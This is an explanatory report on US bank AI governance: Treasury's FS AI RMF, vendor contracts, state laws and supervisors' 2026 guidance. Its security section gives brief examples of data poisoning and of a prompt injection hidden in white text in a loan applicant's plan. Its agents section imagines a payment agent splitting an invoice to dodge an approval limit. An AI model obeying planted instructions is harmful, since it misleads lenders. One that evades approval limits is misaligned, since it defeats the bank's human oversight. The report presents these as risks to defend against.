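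Lowenstein Sandler adds audit rights, exchange of documents, and defined events that require a vendor to report an incident. A large bank may get all of these, but a community bank that pays a software company $20,000 a year has little bargaining power, and the vendor may offer only its standard contract. The community bank could still use the objectives to decide which terms to insist on, or ask its trade association to negotiate common terms for many small banks.

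### Security, human oversight and shutdown

AI systems can be attacked through the data they learn from and the text they read, as well as by ordinary hacking. In data poisoning, an attacker plants misleading examples in a system's training data. A fraudster could send hundreds of small, honest-looking payments to a new account until a fraud-detection tool that learns from recent payments treats the account as safe, then send a large stolen sum there. In a prompt injection, an applicant could hide an instruction in white text in a business plan, telling an AI assistant to describe the business as low-risk.

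Checking where data came from helps against poisoning, because the bank can keep payments from new accounts out of the training data for a while. It does little against an instruction hidden in an applicant's business plan, since the plan really did come from the applicant. A better defence is to limit what the assistant can do, so that a successful attack produces a misleading summary instead of an approved loan. A bank should be able to show that it tried such attacks on its own tools and fixed the weaknesses it found.

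Govern 3.2.1 covers human oversight. An employee's name on a form is not enough to show that a bank's oversight works. If a reviewer approved 2,000 of the fraud tool's recommendations in a month and rejected none, either the tool is excellent or the reviewer is approving them without reading them. The bank could find out by adding a few recommendations that it knows are wrong and checking whether the reviewer rejects them.

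When something goes wrong, the bank needs an incident procedure, which Manage 4.1.6 covers, and possibly a way to stop the system. NIST's Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems that don't perform as intended, according to myctrl.tools, a website that reproduces the text of control frameworks. According to the accompanying guidance, unexpected performance doesn't always increase risk, so someone has to judge whether to switch the system off.

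Switching off an AI tool can cause trouble too. If the bank disconnects its fraud tool, the card processor might let all payments through unchecked or hold every one of them. The bank has to decide in advance how to handle payments without the tool, perhaps by letting those under $200 through and having staff check the rest. The best evidence that this fallback works would be a drill in which employees disconnected the tool on a quiet Sunday, used the fallback for an hour, and recorded what went wrong.

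### What outside experts asked for

American Banker collected requests from outside experts after Treasury's first announcement and compared them with the framework. FTI Consulting dates the matrix to 9 February, so the experts can't have influenced it. The table shows how well the framework matches each request.

| Expert | Request or concern | Closest part of the framework | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
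| David Brumley, Bugcrowd | Whether small and midsize firms can manage third-party AI risks | The vendor objectives and adoption stages | Partial. Better procedures don't give a small bank more bargaining power |
| Chris Radkowski, Pathlock | Protection against compromised data | Standards for data quality and provenance | Good |
| Chris Radkowski | Clear requirements for AI model inventories | Govern 1.6 and its six objectives | Good, although they are voluntary |
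| Chris Radkowski | Human review checkpoints for autonomous systems | Defined roles for human oversight | Partial. A role doesn't settle when a system must wait for approval |
| Ram Varadarajan, Acalvio | Priority for defences against data poisoning and prompt injection | Objectives on provenance and security | Partial. Provenance helps mainly against poisoning |
| Ram Varadarajan | Mandatory real-time guardrails and automatic circuit breakers for agents | Mechanisms for shutdown and deactivation | Weak. They need not be automatic |

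American Banker judges the framework more favorably, especially on the last request. It says the framework meets Varadarajan's request by "explicitly mandating" shutdown mechanisms, but the framework is voluntary and can only recommend them.

The mechanisms also differ from the circuit breaker Varadarajan wanted, which disconnects an agent as soon as its outputs cross a set limit, without waiting for a person. A bank could reasonably claim to have a shutdown mechanism if a manager has the authority and a tested procedure to turn the agent off. But if the agent sends a payment every two seconds and the manager takes ten minutes to respond, the agent sends 300 more payments in that time.

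### Agents that exceed their scope

According to ZwillGen, the framework responds partly to concern that older risk frameworks don't clearly address agentic systems. Lowenstein Sandler mentions several objectives that are useful for AI agents: managing "nonhuman" identities (the accounts under which software logs in), controlling access by role, and keeping logs that cover multiple systems. With these controls, a bank can restrict an agent to the systems it needs and reconstruct what it did.

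An agent can stay within its access rights and still cause harm. Suppose a bank tells an agent to pay suppliers on time and lets it send up to $10,000 without approval. A $27,000 invoice arrives late on Friday, and the agent splits it into three payments of $9,000. Every login is valid and every payment is below the limit, but nobody has approved the $27,000. The bank could add a daily limit for each supplier, but it would have to anticipate the problem before the agent split an invoice this way.

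Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that in cases like this an agent's unexpected steps towards its assigned goal can create weaknesses that are hard to spot in real time, and that the problems can compound if the agent continues to act within the bank's systems. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI*, a research paper from late 2026, distinguishes an agent's capability and access from its intended authority. In the example, the access controls worked, but the bank intended the agent to send no more than $10,000 to a supplier without approval and had failed to turn that limit into a rule the software could enforce.

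CRI's reply to the FSB noted that firms may come to treat agents as "synthetic employees" and would then have to consider who is responsible when one acts outside its intended scope. The comparison has limits, since a bank can discipline an employee who splits an invoice to avoid approval, and the employee knows that. Responsibility for an agent's action might fall on the manager who set the goal, the engineer who set the limit, or the vendor. A responsibility matrix that only lists an owner for the agent may not settle who answers for which kind of error, so the bank should decide this before an incident.

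CRI also warned that agents at different institutions may interact in ways that oversight within each institution doesn't fully capture. For example, one bank's agent holds a $200,000 transfer as a precaution and notifies the receiving bank. The receiving bank's agent treats the notice as a sign of fraud and freezes the customer's other payments. The first agent treats the freeze as confirmation of fraud and extends its hold. The customer can't pay her staff, although neither bank has any evidence of fraud and each bank's log shows a sensible response to a warning.

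Neither bank could have found this problem by testing its own agent alone, because it arises only when the two agents respond to each other. The banks would need a joint test, or a shared rule that one bank's hold doesn't count as evidence at another. The control objectives apply to one firm at a time, so they are a poor fit for such arrangements. Supervisors have since paid more attention to agents. The OCC's November framework for examiners included a way to rank agents by risk.

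### Less time to repair software

CRI told the FSB that advanced AI helps attackers find weaknesses quickly and leaves firms much less time to fix them. It argued that manual repair is now too slow, and that risk managers have to make decisions faster than existing committees were designed to allow.

If a bank installs software updates on the first of each month and a supplier publishes a fix on the 10th, the bank remains exposed for about three weeks. When attackers needed two weeks to work out how to exploit the flaw, they had about a week to attack the bank. If AI lets them work it out in a day, they have nearly three weeks, even though the bank installs updates as quickly as before.

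By late 2026, regulators were treating the threat as urgent. On 29 September, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that boards and managers should be active in preventing cyber incidents (Campbell, *Bowman*, 2026). She also wanted supervision to reflect a bank's size and complexity. In October, Ofonagoro reported in *Banks Are Embracing AI* (2026) that US and European regulators were scrutinising banks' use of AI agents, their cyber safeguards and their ability to recover from serious disruptions.

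The Dubai paper, which covers developments up to 23 October, devotes its first chapter to the "narrowing response window". The chapter discusses multi-step attacks coordinated by AI, the difficulties of older systems, and the "time to verified exposure reduction". For a bank, the last of these suggests counting the hours until someone has confirmed that attackers can no longer use a flaw, which may be well after most machines were updated.

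The FS AI RMF could speed up or delay an urgent fix to a bank's chatbot. Its incident objectives give the bank a reason to write an emergency procedure, and with an accurate inventory staff can quickly find which tools contain a faulty component. But the bank might respond to the many Govern objectives by sending every change to an AI tool through a committee that meets monthly, so an urgent fix would wait for the next meeting. To avoid this, the bank could name two people who may approve an emergency fix within hours and have the committee review it afterwards.

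AI can shorten the defenders' work too. CRI agrees that AI strengthens real-time cyber defence, and a software company can use the same kind of tool as the attackers to find flaws in its own code first. A community bank mostly benefits through its vendors, since it can't repair their code. It could ask them to commit, in their service level agreements, to a deadline for fixing serious flaws.

Faster updates also carry a risk, because a poorly tested update can stop payments. The bank therefore needs to recover well too. The Dubai paper includes the task of completing unfinished work and reconciling the results. If a payment system stops with 400 transfers in progress, staff have to restart it and then do the harder work of finding out which transfers went through. Otherwise, some suppliers will be paid twice and others not at all.

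### Dependence on the same few models

CRI also warned about concentration. Banks, insurers and asset managers may rely on a small number of similar models or the same infrastructure, so a serious failure in one widely used model could spread across the financial system almost at once. CRI wants regulators to treat this as a shared threat to stability that needs coordinated oversight, not only as a matter between each firm and its vendor.

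A calculation shows why a firm's own controls can't solve the problem. Suppose 100 banks each use an AI tool that has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one bank has trouble on an average day, and the chance that ten or more have trouble on the same day is less than one in a million. If all 100 banks use the same model and it fails for everyone at once, they all have trouble together on average one day in 100.

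The average number of failures is the same in both cases. Each bank's own records are the same too, and show a tool that works 99% of the time. An auditor who visited any one bank might reasonably conclude that its risk was low.

A second supplier can make a bank somewhat safer, but not if both suppliers' chatbots use the same language model. CRI proposed that firms keep an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components, dependencies and data sources behind each use of AI. A bank with such a list would learn that its two suppliers depend on the same model, and could look for a third or keep a manual fallback. But if hundreds of banks had chosen the same backup, they might overload it if they all switched at once.

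Shared models can cause harm even when they work. If many lenders' models detect falling sales at restaurants in the same week and the lenders cut the restaurants' credit, some that could have survived may close. Each lender's decision is prudent on its own, but together the cuts make defaults more likely. CRI's reply quotes the FSB's concern that correlated use of AI could worsen market stress and shortages of ready cash.

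The FSB's proposals have the same limitation as the framework. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026) reported in June that the FSB had called on financial institutions to create safeguards against AI-related risks. CRI replied that practices at individual institutions are necessary but may not fully address systemic risks, and encouraged the FSB to consider a separate analysis of the whole system. The request is notable because CRI is an industry coalition, and such an analysis could lead to more demands on its members.

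The framework could still supply some of the information for that analysis. If banks recorded the language model underlying each tool in their inventories, and used consistent model names, a supervisor could combine the lists and see how many banks would lose their chatbots or fraud tools if one model failed. An inventory that says only "chatbot, supplied by vendor" would not help.

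## Whether the documents bind anyone, and who uses them

Neither the AI Lexicon nor the FS AI RMF creates a legal duty. The U.S. Treasury Department said the resources focus on "practical implementation rather than prescriptive requirements", and its press releases set no deadline, reporting duty or penalty. Treasury doesn't examine banks for compliance with either document. The OCC, which examines national banks, is a bureau of Treasury but supervises independently.

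ZwillGen classes both documents as "soft law", meaning guidance that nobody can enforce directly. Soft law can gain force if examiners, auditors, business partners, courts, state legislatures or others with power over a bank start to use it.

### Examiners' questions

The framework would gain force in an examination if an examiner asked a bank for evidence for each of its objectives, or criticised the bank for lacking something that only the framework calls for. Lowenstein Sandler expects this to happen, with the framework becoming "examination scaffolding" much as the FFIEC's standards did for banks' computer systems.

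An industry coalition publishes the FS AI RMF, whereas the FFIEC consists of the agencies that examine banks, and this difference weakens the comparison. The coalition's CRI Profile is a better precedent. When the FFIEC retired its own cybersecurity self-assessment tool in 2025, it named the Profile among the alternatives banks could consider, but they remained free to choose another tool.

In 2026, the umbrella group of state bank supervisors published its own material on AI, with questions, documents and risk tiers that its members' examiners may use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. By mid-November, they were making AI oversight part of routine supervision, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026).

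The OCC issued its own framework for examiners the same month. Its executive summary sets out sixteen components and doesn't mention the FS AI RMF. The framework isn't legally binding, but banks typically comply closely with such guidance, as Schroeder notes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026). A compliance officer with a week to prepare for an OCC visit would therefore be wise to start with the OCC's components.

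No regulator appears to have adopted the FS AI RMF as an examination standard by early December 2026. Data Science & Engineering Experts reported in October that no financial regulator had made even the underlying NIST framework a rule. Individual examiners may use parts of the FS AI RMF, but the public might never find out because examination reports are confidential.

The lexicon could also reach examiners informally. Anjelica Dortch of the Independent Community Bankers of America told Kuehner-Hebert that examiners are one of its audiences, since some are still learning about the technology. The FFIEC told Congress it had given examiners several training opportunities on AI, according to Tandem's *What Are the Regulators Saying About Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). It is unclear whether the training used the lexicon.

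### Internal audit and vendor contracts

A bank's board can make the framework binding inside the bank by passing a resolution. Suppose the board of the imaginary community bank commits the bank to meeting all 193 objectives for the Evolving stage by the end of 2027. The internal auditor can then test the bank against that commitment and report every objective the bank misses, even if no regulator has acted.

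If the bank's policy commits it to meeting 193 objectives by a deadline and it meets only 130, it will have a written record of breaking that policy 63 times, which an examiner or an opposing lawyer may read. ZwillGen advises firms to document their reasons for any deviation from the framework. The board could go further and commit only to the objectives that matter most for its AI tools, and note why the rest can wait.

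ZwillGen expects the framework to influence what internal auditors look for, and some banks have probably begun to use it this way. But audit plans are private, and no bank appears to have published one based on the framework.

A contract can bind a vendor in the same way, if it includes a clause that refers to the framework. The framework is also meant for firms' suppliers, and Krieg DeVault recommends that banks update their contracts to reflect AI risks, controls and audit expectations. But a promise to "comply with the FS AI RMF" would be hard to enforce, because the framework has no pass mark and the objectives that apply depend on the customer's adoption stage. A chatbot vendor with 40 client banks at three different stages wouldn't know which objectives it had promised to meet. A clause that required quarterly accuracy figures would be much easier to check.

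If the vendor's mistake harms a customer, the bank is still responsible to the customer, and even a good contract clause at most lets the bank recover its costs from the vendor. Lawyers have recommended such clauses since the spring of 2026, but there is no public example of a contract that makes the framework binding.

### Reasonable care in lawsuits

When a customer sues a bank for carelessness, the court has to decide what a reasonable bank would have done. US courts generally let both sides cite industry standards as evidence of this, but don't treat them as conclusive. A customer's lawyer could argue that more than 100 financial institutions helped write a framework that recommends monitoring AI tools in use, and that this bank never monitored its own. A bank that had monitored its tool could cite the same framework in its defence.

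ZwillGen advises its clients to resist any argument that a definition in the lexicon sets a binding standard of care, but it expects people to use the lexicon as persuasive support for what counts as reasonable AI governance. Similarly, Goodwin's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026) notes that NIST's cybersecurity resources are voluntary for most organisations but affect how outsiders view those that follow them.

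FTI Consulting claims, without citing a case, that a firm's adoption stage will change its exposure to litigation. This could happen if a bank classified itself as Minimal while its AI was approving loans. A lawyer could then show that the bank had skipped 104 objectives because of a wrong answer on its own questionnaire. The bank might have been better off in court without the questionnaire, but it would also have been less likely to notice its mistake.

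US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT cited in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. Growth was measured from a low base, since few people had used a generative AI chatbot in 2021, and the figure covers more than banking. No court appears to have relied on the lexicon or the framework by early December 2026. Lawsuits often take years, so ten months after publication is too soon to conclude that courts will ignore the two documents.

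### State laws and Colorado's reversal

A state legislature could give a voluntary framework the most direct legal value by promising some protection to companies that follow it. Colorado did this in its AI Act of 2024, which required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems. Under a rebuttable presumption, a court would have assumed that a company following the NIST AI RMF or the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 had taken reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise. Because the FS AI RMF keeps NIST's structure and wording, a bank that followed it could have argued that it qualified for the presumption.

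That protection no longer exists. Colorado had already postponed the act from February to June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. GLACIS (2026), a vendor's guide to state AI laws, lists the NIST presumption among the provisions repealed before taking effect. The state also repealed the duty of reasonable care, so a presumption that a company had met it would serve no purpose. Older articles that advise banks to follow NIST's framework for protection in Colorado are out of date.

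Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation. That concern led to a bipartisan legislative committee, and the new law follows its recommendations. The law covers automated technology that materially influences important decisions about consumers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it.

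Colorado's new law shifts from governance programmes and impact assessments to disclosures, explanations after an unfavourable decision, rights to correct data, and meaningful human review, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. LawFuel lists financial services and insurance among the decisions covered, but EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that many industries are exempt, so a lender has to check the exemptions before relying on these summaries.

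A lender covered by the law could use its FS AI RMF records to prepare an explanation for a rejected applicant. Good governance records would not excuse a failure to send one.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, offers a defence to some companies that discover a violation themselves and substantially comply with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. A bank could argue that the FS AI RMF qualifies, since Treasury released it and it builds on NIST's own framework, but no court appears to have ruled on this.

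### Predictions that the framework will harden

Many lawyers and consultants expect that banks will end up having to follow the framework. Krieg DeVault thinks it is likely to shape regulators' expectations and examinations. ZwillGen expects it to become an important reference even if no regulator expressly adopts it. FTI Consulting calls it a "new regulatory sheriff", which is misleading because the framework has no enforcement power. *The AI Governance Debt*, a promotional paper from the technology company Persistent Systems, promises to explain why "a voluntary framework rarely stays voluntary".

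Some of these firms earn money when boards believe the framework will soon be compulsory, because those boards are more likely to hire them. FTI Consulting and Persistent Systems sell help with this kind of work, KPMG's guide to the framework has a section on KPMG's own services, and Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* ends with the firm's experience in developing AI compliance strategies for clients. Their predictions could still be right, and lawyers who help banks through examinations may see a change in examiners' requests long before the public does.

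Treasury's position doesn't strictly contradict the firms', since Treasury described its intent and the firms are predicting what others will do. A voluntary document can still acquire legal value, as NIST's framework briefly seemed likely to do in Colorado.

The events of 2026 support a weaker version of the prediction. Supervisors want banks to govern, test and document their AI, and the OCC's sixteen components cover much the same subjects as the framework, including vendors, data and human oversight. A bank that works through the FS AI RMF will therefore probably be better prepared for an examination. But the framework remains optional, and the state supervisors and the OCC each wrote their own documents instead of telling examiners to use its 230 objectives.

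### The law that binds a lender anyway

Wolters Kluwer (2026) noted in January that the US had no comprehensive federal law on AI, and that banks had to manage AI risks under existing law. The table below gives examples of relevant laws. Lowenstein Sandler ties the framework's fairness objectives to the first three, and Wolters Kluwer cites the fourth for data protection.

| Law | What it requires | How an AI tool could lead to a violation |
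|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lenders must not discriminate by race, sex and certain other characteristics, and must give reasons for refusing credit | A refusal letter gives a reason that the model didn't use |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | A lender must tell a person when a credit report contributed to a refusal, and who supplied it | The model uses a credit report, but the letter doesn't mention it |
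| Bans on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices | Firms must not mislead consumers or treat them unfairly | A chatbot promises a fee waiver that doesn't exist |
| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act | Financial firms must protect customers' personal information | An employee pastes account records into a public chatbot |

None of these laws has an exception for AI, and they apply to banks at every adoption stage. A bank at the Initial stage, with 21 objectives, has the same duty to explain a refusal as a bank at the Embedded stage, with 230.

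In 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau narrowed fair-lending law by removing disparate-impact claims from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group without a good enough business reason, even if the lender meant no harm. Previously, a gap between a loan model's approval rates for men and women could have been enough to start a claim under Regulation B. Now the claimant needs evidence that the lender treated women differently because of their sex, for example by choosing a model input as a proxy for sex.

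A bank would still be unwise to stop testing for such gaps. The Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, allows disparate-impact claims under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, and some states have their own rules. Private claimants may argue that the Bureau has misread the 1974 act. A large gap can also be the first sign that a model is using a stand-in for sex or race, which remains illegal. A bank that follows the framework's objectives on bias testing may do more than Regulation B now requires.

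### A refusal that meets the objective and breaks the law

The reverse can also happen. Suppose the owner of a bakery with yearly sales of $180,000 asks the imaginary bank for a $30,000 loan. The model rejects the application, mainly because her account was overdrawn on 19 of the last 60 days. The bank's letter software chooses from a list of 12 reasons, which its lawyers approved before the bank bought the model. Overdrafts aren't on the list, so the software moves to the next factor that is, and the bank tells her that her business is too new.

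The relevant objective is GV-1.1.1, which covers applying the law and checking compliance with it. The bank has entered the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in its register and made the head of lending responsible for it. Every quarter, a compliance officer reads 50 refusal letters to check that each went out within 30 days and gave a reason from the approved list. All 50 pass, so the bank marks the objective as met, and an auditor might well agree.

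The letter to the baker still violates Regulation B, which requires a lender to state the main reasons for a refusal and to be specific. The mistake may lead her to wait two years for her business to grow older, when she could have cleared her overdrafts in two months and applied again.

Regulation B excuses an inadvertent error in a refusal notice, such as a printing fault, if the lender had procedures reasonably adapted to prevent it. Records kept for the framework's GV-1.1.1 could help a bank prove that it had them. The exception wouldn't cover the baker's letter, because the lawyers chose the list deliberately and thought it was good enough, and the regulation's official commentary doesn't count an error of legal judgement as inadvertent. The baker could sue for her losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000.

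The bank's quarterly check tested the wrong thing, so the bank arguably never met GV-1.1.1. A better check would compare the reason in each letter with the factor that counted most in the model. But the objective lets the bank choose the test, so the bank could make this mistake in good faith. A judge would look at the letter and the model's output, and the bank's entry in the matrix would make little difference.

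### Who says they use the framework

Many organisations have publicised the framework, but banks that say they use it are hard to find. The most likely users are the more than 100 institutions that took part in developing it, though a bank may have sent an employee to meetings without changing its own controls.

The Cyber Risk Institute replied to the Financial Stability Board's consultation by asking the Board to cite the FS AI RMF in the appendix to its final report. It argued that this would keep the Board's guidance in line with "current industry execution". The reply gives no figures on how many firms had adopted the framework, although they would have supported the request.

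Trade groups have mostly explained or promoted the framework. The Independent Community Bankers of America described it to members in its magazine in September, with comments from Dortch and advisers at two accounting firms. The article gives examples of how community banks use AI, such as automating reports on changes to customer files, but doesn't name any bank that has completed the questionnaire.

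Vendors mention the framework to sell related products. Watson (2026), in *AI Is Becoming a Bank Risk-Control Problem, Not Just a Tech Experiment*, describes it alongside the work of an engineer at Theom.ai, a data security company whose software addresses similar problems. The engineer sensibly argues that an AI agent shouldn't receive all of an employee's permissions. Watson doesn't say whether Theom.ai's customers follow the framework, but reports that six banks had published voluntary principles for AI agents that influence purchases, so some banks are willing to make public commitments on AI.

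The available surveys don't measure how many institutions use the FS AI RMF. *AI Risk Management Framework: A Practical Approach for Financial Institutions* (2026), an online guide from March, cites a survey by the industry association ProSight in which 54% of banks already had AI in production, but only 12% of chief risk officers called their AI governance highly developed. This suggests that many banks could use help with AI governance, but it doesn't show whether they got it from the FS AI RMF, which was about a month old when the guide appeared.

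Grant Thornton's survey of 950 business leaders found that 58% of organisations with fully integrated AI reported revenue growth from it, compared with 15% of those still running pilots. A partner at the firm told Kuehner-Hebert that financial institutions with strong frameworks grow faster because they are confident in their controls. The survey figures don't establish this, because they compare organisations by how far they have integrated AI, not by how well they govern it. Organisations still running pilots have also had little chance to earn money from AI.

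Nobody appears to have evaluated the framework's effect. Treasury's main claim, that the documents would help firms adopt AI faster, would be fairly easy to test. A researcher could ask 50 banks that use the framework and 50 similar banks that don't how many months their last AI tool took to go from proposal to launch. The framework's effect on safety would be harder to measure, because a bank with better monitoring will find more of its own mistakes and may look worse than a bank that never checks.

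## How the framework fits with supervisors' guidance issued later in 2026

The partnership used SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 letter on model risk management, as one of its references when it wrote the FS AI RMF. Model risk management is the testing, documenting and monitoring that protect banks from errors in quantitative models and from misuse of them. Federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 two months after Treasury released the framework. In November 2026, the OCC also issued guidance on AI for its examiners. A bank that adopted the framework in February now has to fit it to both the replacement for SR 11-7 and the OCC's guidance.

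### What changed in model risk management

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued joint guidance (Federal Reserve SR 26-2, OCC Bulletin 2026-13). The table compares the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) with the letter it replaced.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into estimates | A complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to do so |
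| AI | No mention | Covers AI models, except generative and agentic ones |
| Banks it mainly concerns | Banks of any size at the Federal Reserve and the OCC, and mostly those with at least $1 billion in assets at the FDIC | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| If a bank doesn't follow it | No assurance against criticism | No supervisory criticism for that reason alone |

The new definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet that multiplies a balance by an interest rate. It also excludes software that follows fixed rules, but only if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies them. For example, a fraud filter that blocks payments above $5,000 isn't a model if a manager chose the limit arbitrarily, but the bank could reasonably treat it as one if an analyst set the limit by fitting a curve to past fraud losses.

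The agencies want banks to put the most effort into their most important models. Suppose a bank with $50 billion in assets uses one model to predict defaults on $10 billion of mortgages and another to forecast how many people will visit each branch. Under the guidance, a model's materiality depends on its exposure, meaning how much business relies on its output, and on its purpose. The mortgage model ranks high on both, so it needs thorough testing by people independent enough to challenge its developers. If the bank decides that the branch model is immaterial, it could just keep the model on a list, monitor its performance, and watch for changes that would make it more important.

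Staff validate a model by assessing whether its design makes sense, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and monitoring it as conditions change. For some models, the agencies accept that measuring interpretability or comparing the model with others may be more practical than evaluating the underlying theory. This gives some support to the Cyber Risk Institute (CRI), which prefers testing complex models to explaining them fully. But the agencies were referring to conventional models, while CRI's argument also covers purchased language models.

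The $30 billion threshold excludes most US banks. In practice, a smaller bank needs the guidance only if it has many models, complex models, or business outside traditional community banking, although the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that the guidance is "applicable to all community banks", subject to its limitations. The imaginary community bank, with its fraud scores and one purchased loan model, probably doesn't need it. The bank still has to manage those tools, but the agencies expect its ordinary risk management to be enough.

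If a $50 billion bank never tested its mortgage model and lost heavily on the loans, an examiner could not criticise the bank simply for ignoring SR 26-2. The examiner could still act against any unsafe lending or violation of law that resulted from poor control of the model.

An opinion article in American Banker argues that the promise is unlikely to change much. It notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found SR 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act even though the agencies had called it guidance. The article concludes that SR 11-7 carried the full weight of a supervisory expectation and that its successor, SR 26-2, has the same structure. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the Act determines what agencies must submit to Congress, and a document can be a rule for that purpose without creating duties a court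 would enforce. SR 26-2 also contains an explicit assurance that SR 11-7 lacked.

The OCC withdrew several other documents on the same day, including its handbook for examining model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring that had an appendix on compliance problems. Lenders still have to obey fair-lending law, but they have one fewer official guide to applying it to credit scores. The FS AI RMF's objectives on bias testing are therefore a little more useful to them than they were in February.

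### Why generative and agentic AI fall outside

In a footnote, the agencies said they excluded generative and agentic AI because these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". They didn't elaborate, but the methods in the guidance suggest another reason, which is that these systems are harder to validate. A validator can compare a loan model's predicted default rate of 3% with the actual rate a year later, but someone has to read a chatbot's paragraph about mortgages to judge whether it is correct, because no later event will show this. A vendor may also change the chatbot several times before a validator finishes testing the first version.

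The American Banker article agrees that SR 11-7 didn't suit large language models, and says that applying it rigidly was slowing careful deployment. It objects that the agencies removed an unsuitable framework without providing another. The American Bankers Association, by contrast, welcomed the guidance for leaving room for responsible innovation.

The exclusion makes little difference for a chatbot that only writes prose, which wouldn't count as a model anyway, because a model by definition produces quantitative estimates. It matters more when a generative system produces a number. Suppose a $50 billion bank replaces its statistical credit score with a language model that reads each loan file and returns a score from 300 to 850. The change would take the bank's credit score outside the guidance, even though the new score is harder to test and is used for the same decisions. That could give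 a bank a reason to switch if it wanted to avoid the work of validation.

The same footnote says banks should still use their own risk management and governance to choose controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover. The agencies didn't specify those controls. The FS AI RMF is one source banks can use, since its objectives apply to all kinds of AI.

The table shows which document is relevant to each tool at a national bank with more than $30 billion in assets. It includes the OCC's November framework, which the OCC describes as more applicable to generative and agentic systems because the April guidance covers the rest.

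| Tool | April guidance on models | OCC framework, November | FS AI RMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical fraud score | Yes | Less relevant | Yes |
| Statistical loan model | Yes | Less relevant | Yes |
| Chatbot built on a language model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Staff writing assistant | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rules-based agent that sends payments | Probably not | Yes | Only if the bank counts it as AI |

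Between April and November, a bank with a new chatbot had little guidance from federal supervisors on AI. General guidance, such as the agencies' 2023 document on third parties, still applied to the chatbot's vendor, but it didn't cover how to test for invented answers. The FS AI RMF was probably most useful during these months, because it was already available and written for financial firms.

A bank that used the framework to write its AI policy may also need to make a small update, because it may have promised to validate models "in line with SR 11-7", a letter the agencies have withdrawn. The bank should cite the new guidance for its statistical models and write its own testing standard for generative tools. Otherwise, an auditor could hold a chatbot to a standard that no supervisor ever applied to it in its current form.

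Further changes are likely. In April, the agencies said they would soon ask for public comment on model risk management, particularly banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54 on 4 November. The attached framework helps examiners evaluate how national banks use AI in lending, payments, fraud detection, customer service and other ordinary business. The OCC now calls AI "super intelligence". It said it had prepared the document with the help of AI and that a human had reviewed, edited and approved it.

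The OCC's framework for examiners sets no supervisory expectations for banks, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners are to adjust their work to the importance of each use of AI and, at community banks, to the bank's size and complexity.

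The framework has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. Two components, human control and cybersecurity, each appear under two pillars. The illustrative examples in the last column concern an agent that pays a bank's suppliers.

| Pillar | Components | What an examiner might ask about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Which accounts may it pay from, and who may give it instructions? |
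| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | How much could it lose before someone noticed? |
| Control | Human control, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity | Which payments need a person's approval? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability, human control, performance monitoring, reporting and transparency | Which executive hears about failed or duplicate payments? |
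| Resilience | Operational resilience, cybersecurity | How would staff pay suppliers if they had to turn it off? |
| Assurance | Testing, documentation and auditability, vendor risk, internal audit and independent challenge | Who has checked that the payment limit works? |

Most of these subjects also appear in the FS AI RMF, but Morrison Foerster describes several points especially useful for newer systems. Under data governance, for example, a bank may consider the data an AI tool creates as well as the data it receives. A customer who types her account number into a chatbot leaves a copy in the chat log, and perhaps another in a file of conversations the vendor uses for testing. A bank that protects its account database carefully could still overlook both copies.

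For monitoring, the OCC distinguishes average performance from rare events that could cause serious harm. If an agent handles 10,000 payments correctly and sends one payment of $2 million to a criminal, its accuracy is 99.99%. A monthly report that gives only this percentage would make the agent look excellent, so the bank also needs an alert for large payments to new accounts.

Operational resilience extends to AI agents that a bank doesn't own. A customer's personal agent might log in to the bank's website to move savings between accounts, misread a page, and submit the same transfer 40 times. The bank can't put that agent through a vendor review, but it can limit repeated transfers and decide in advance when to block such an agent and how to reach the customer.

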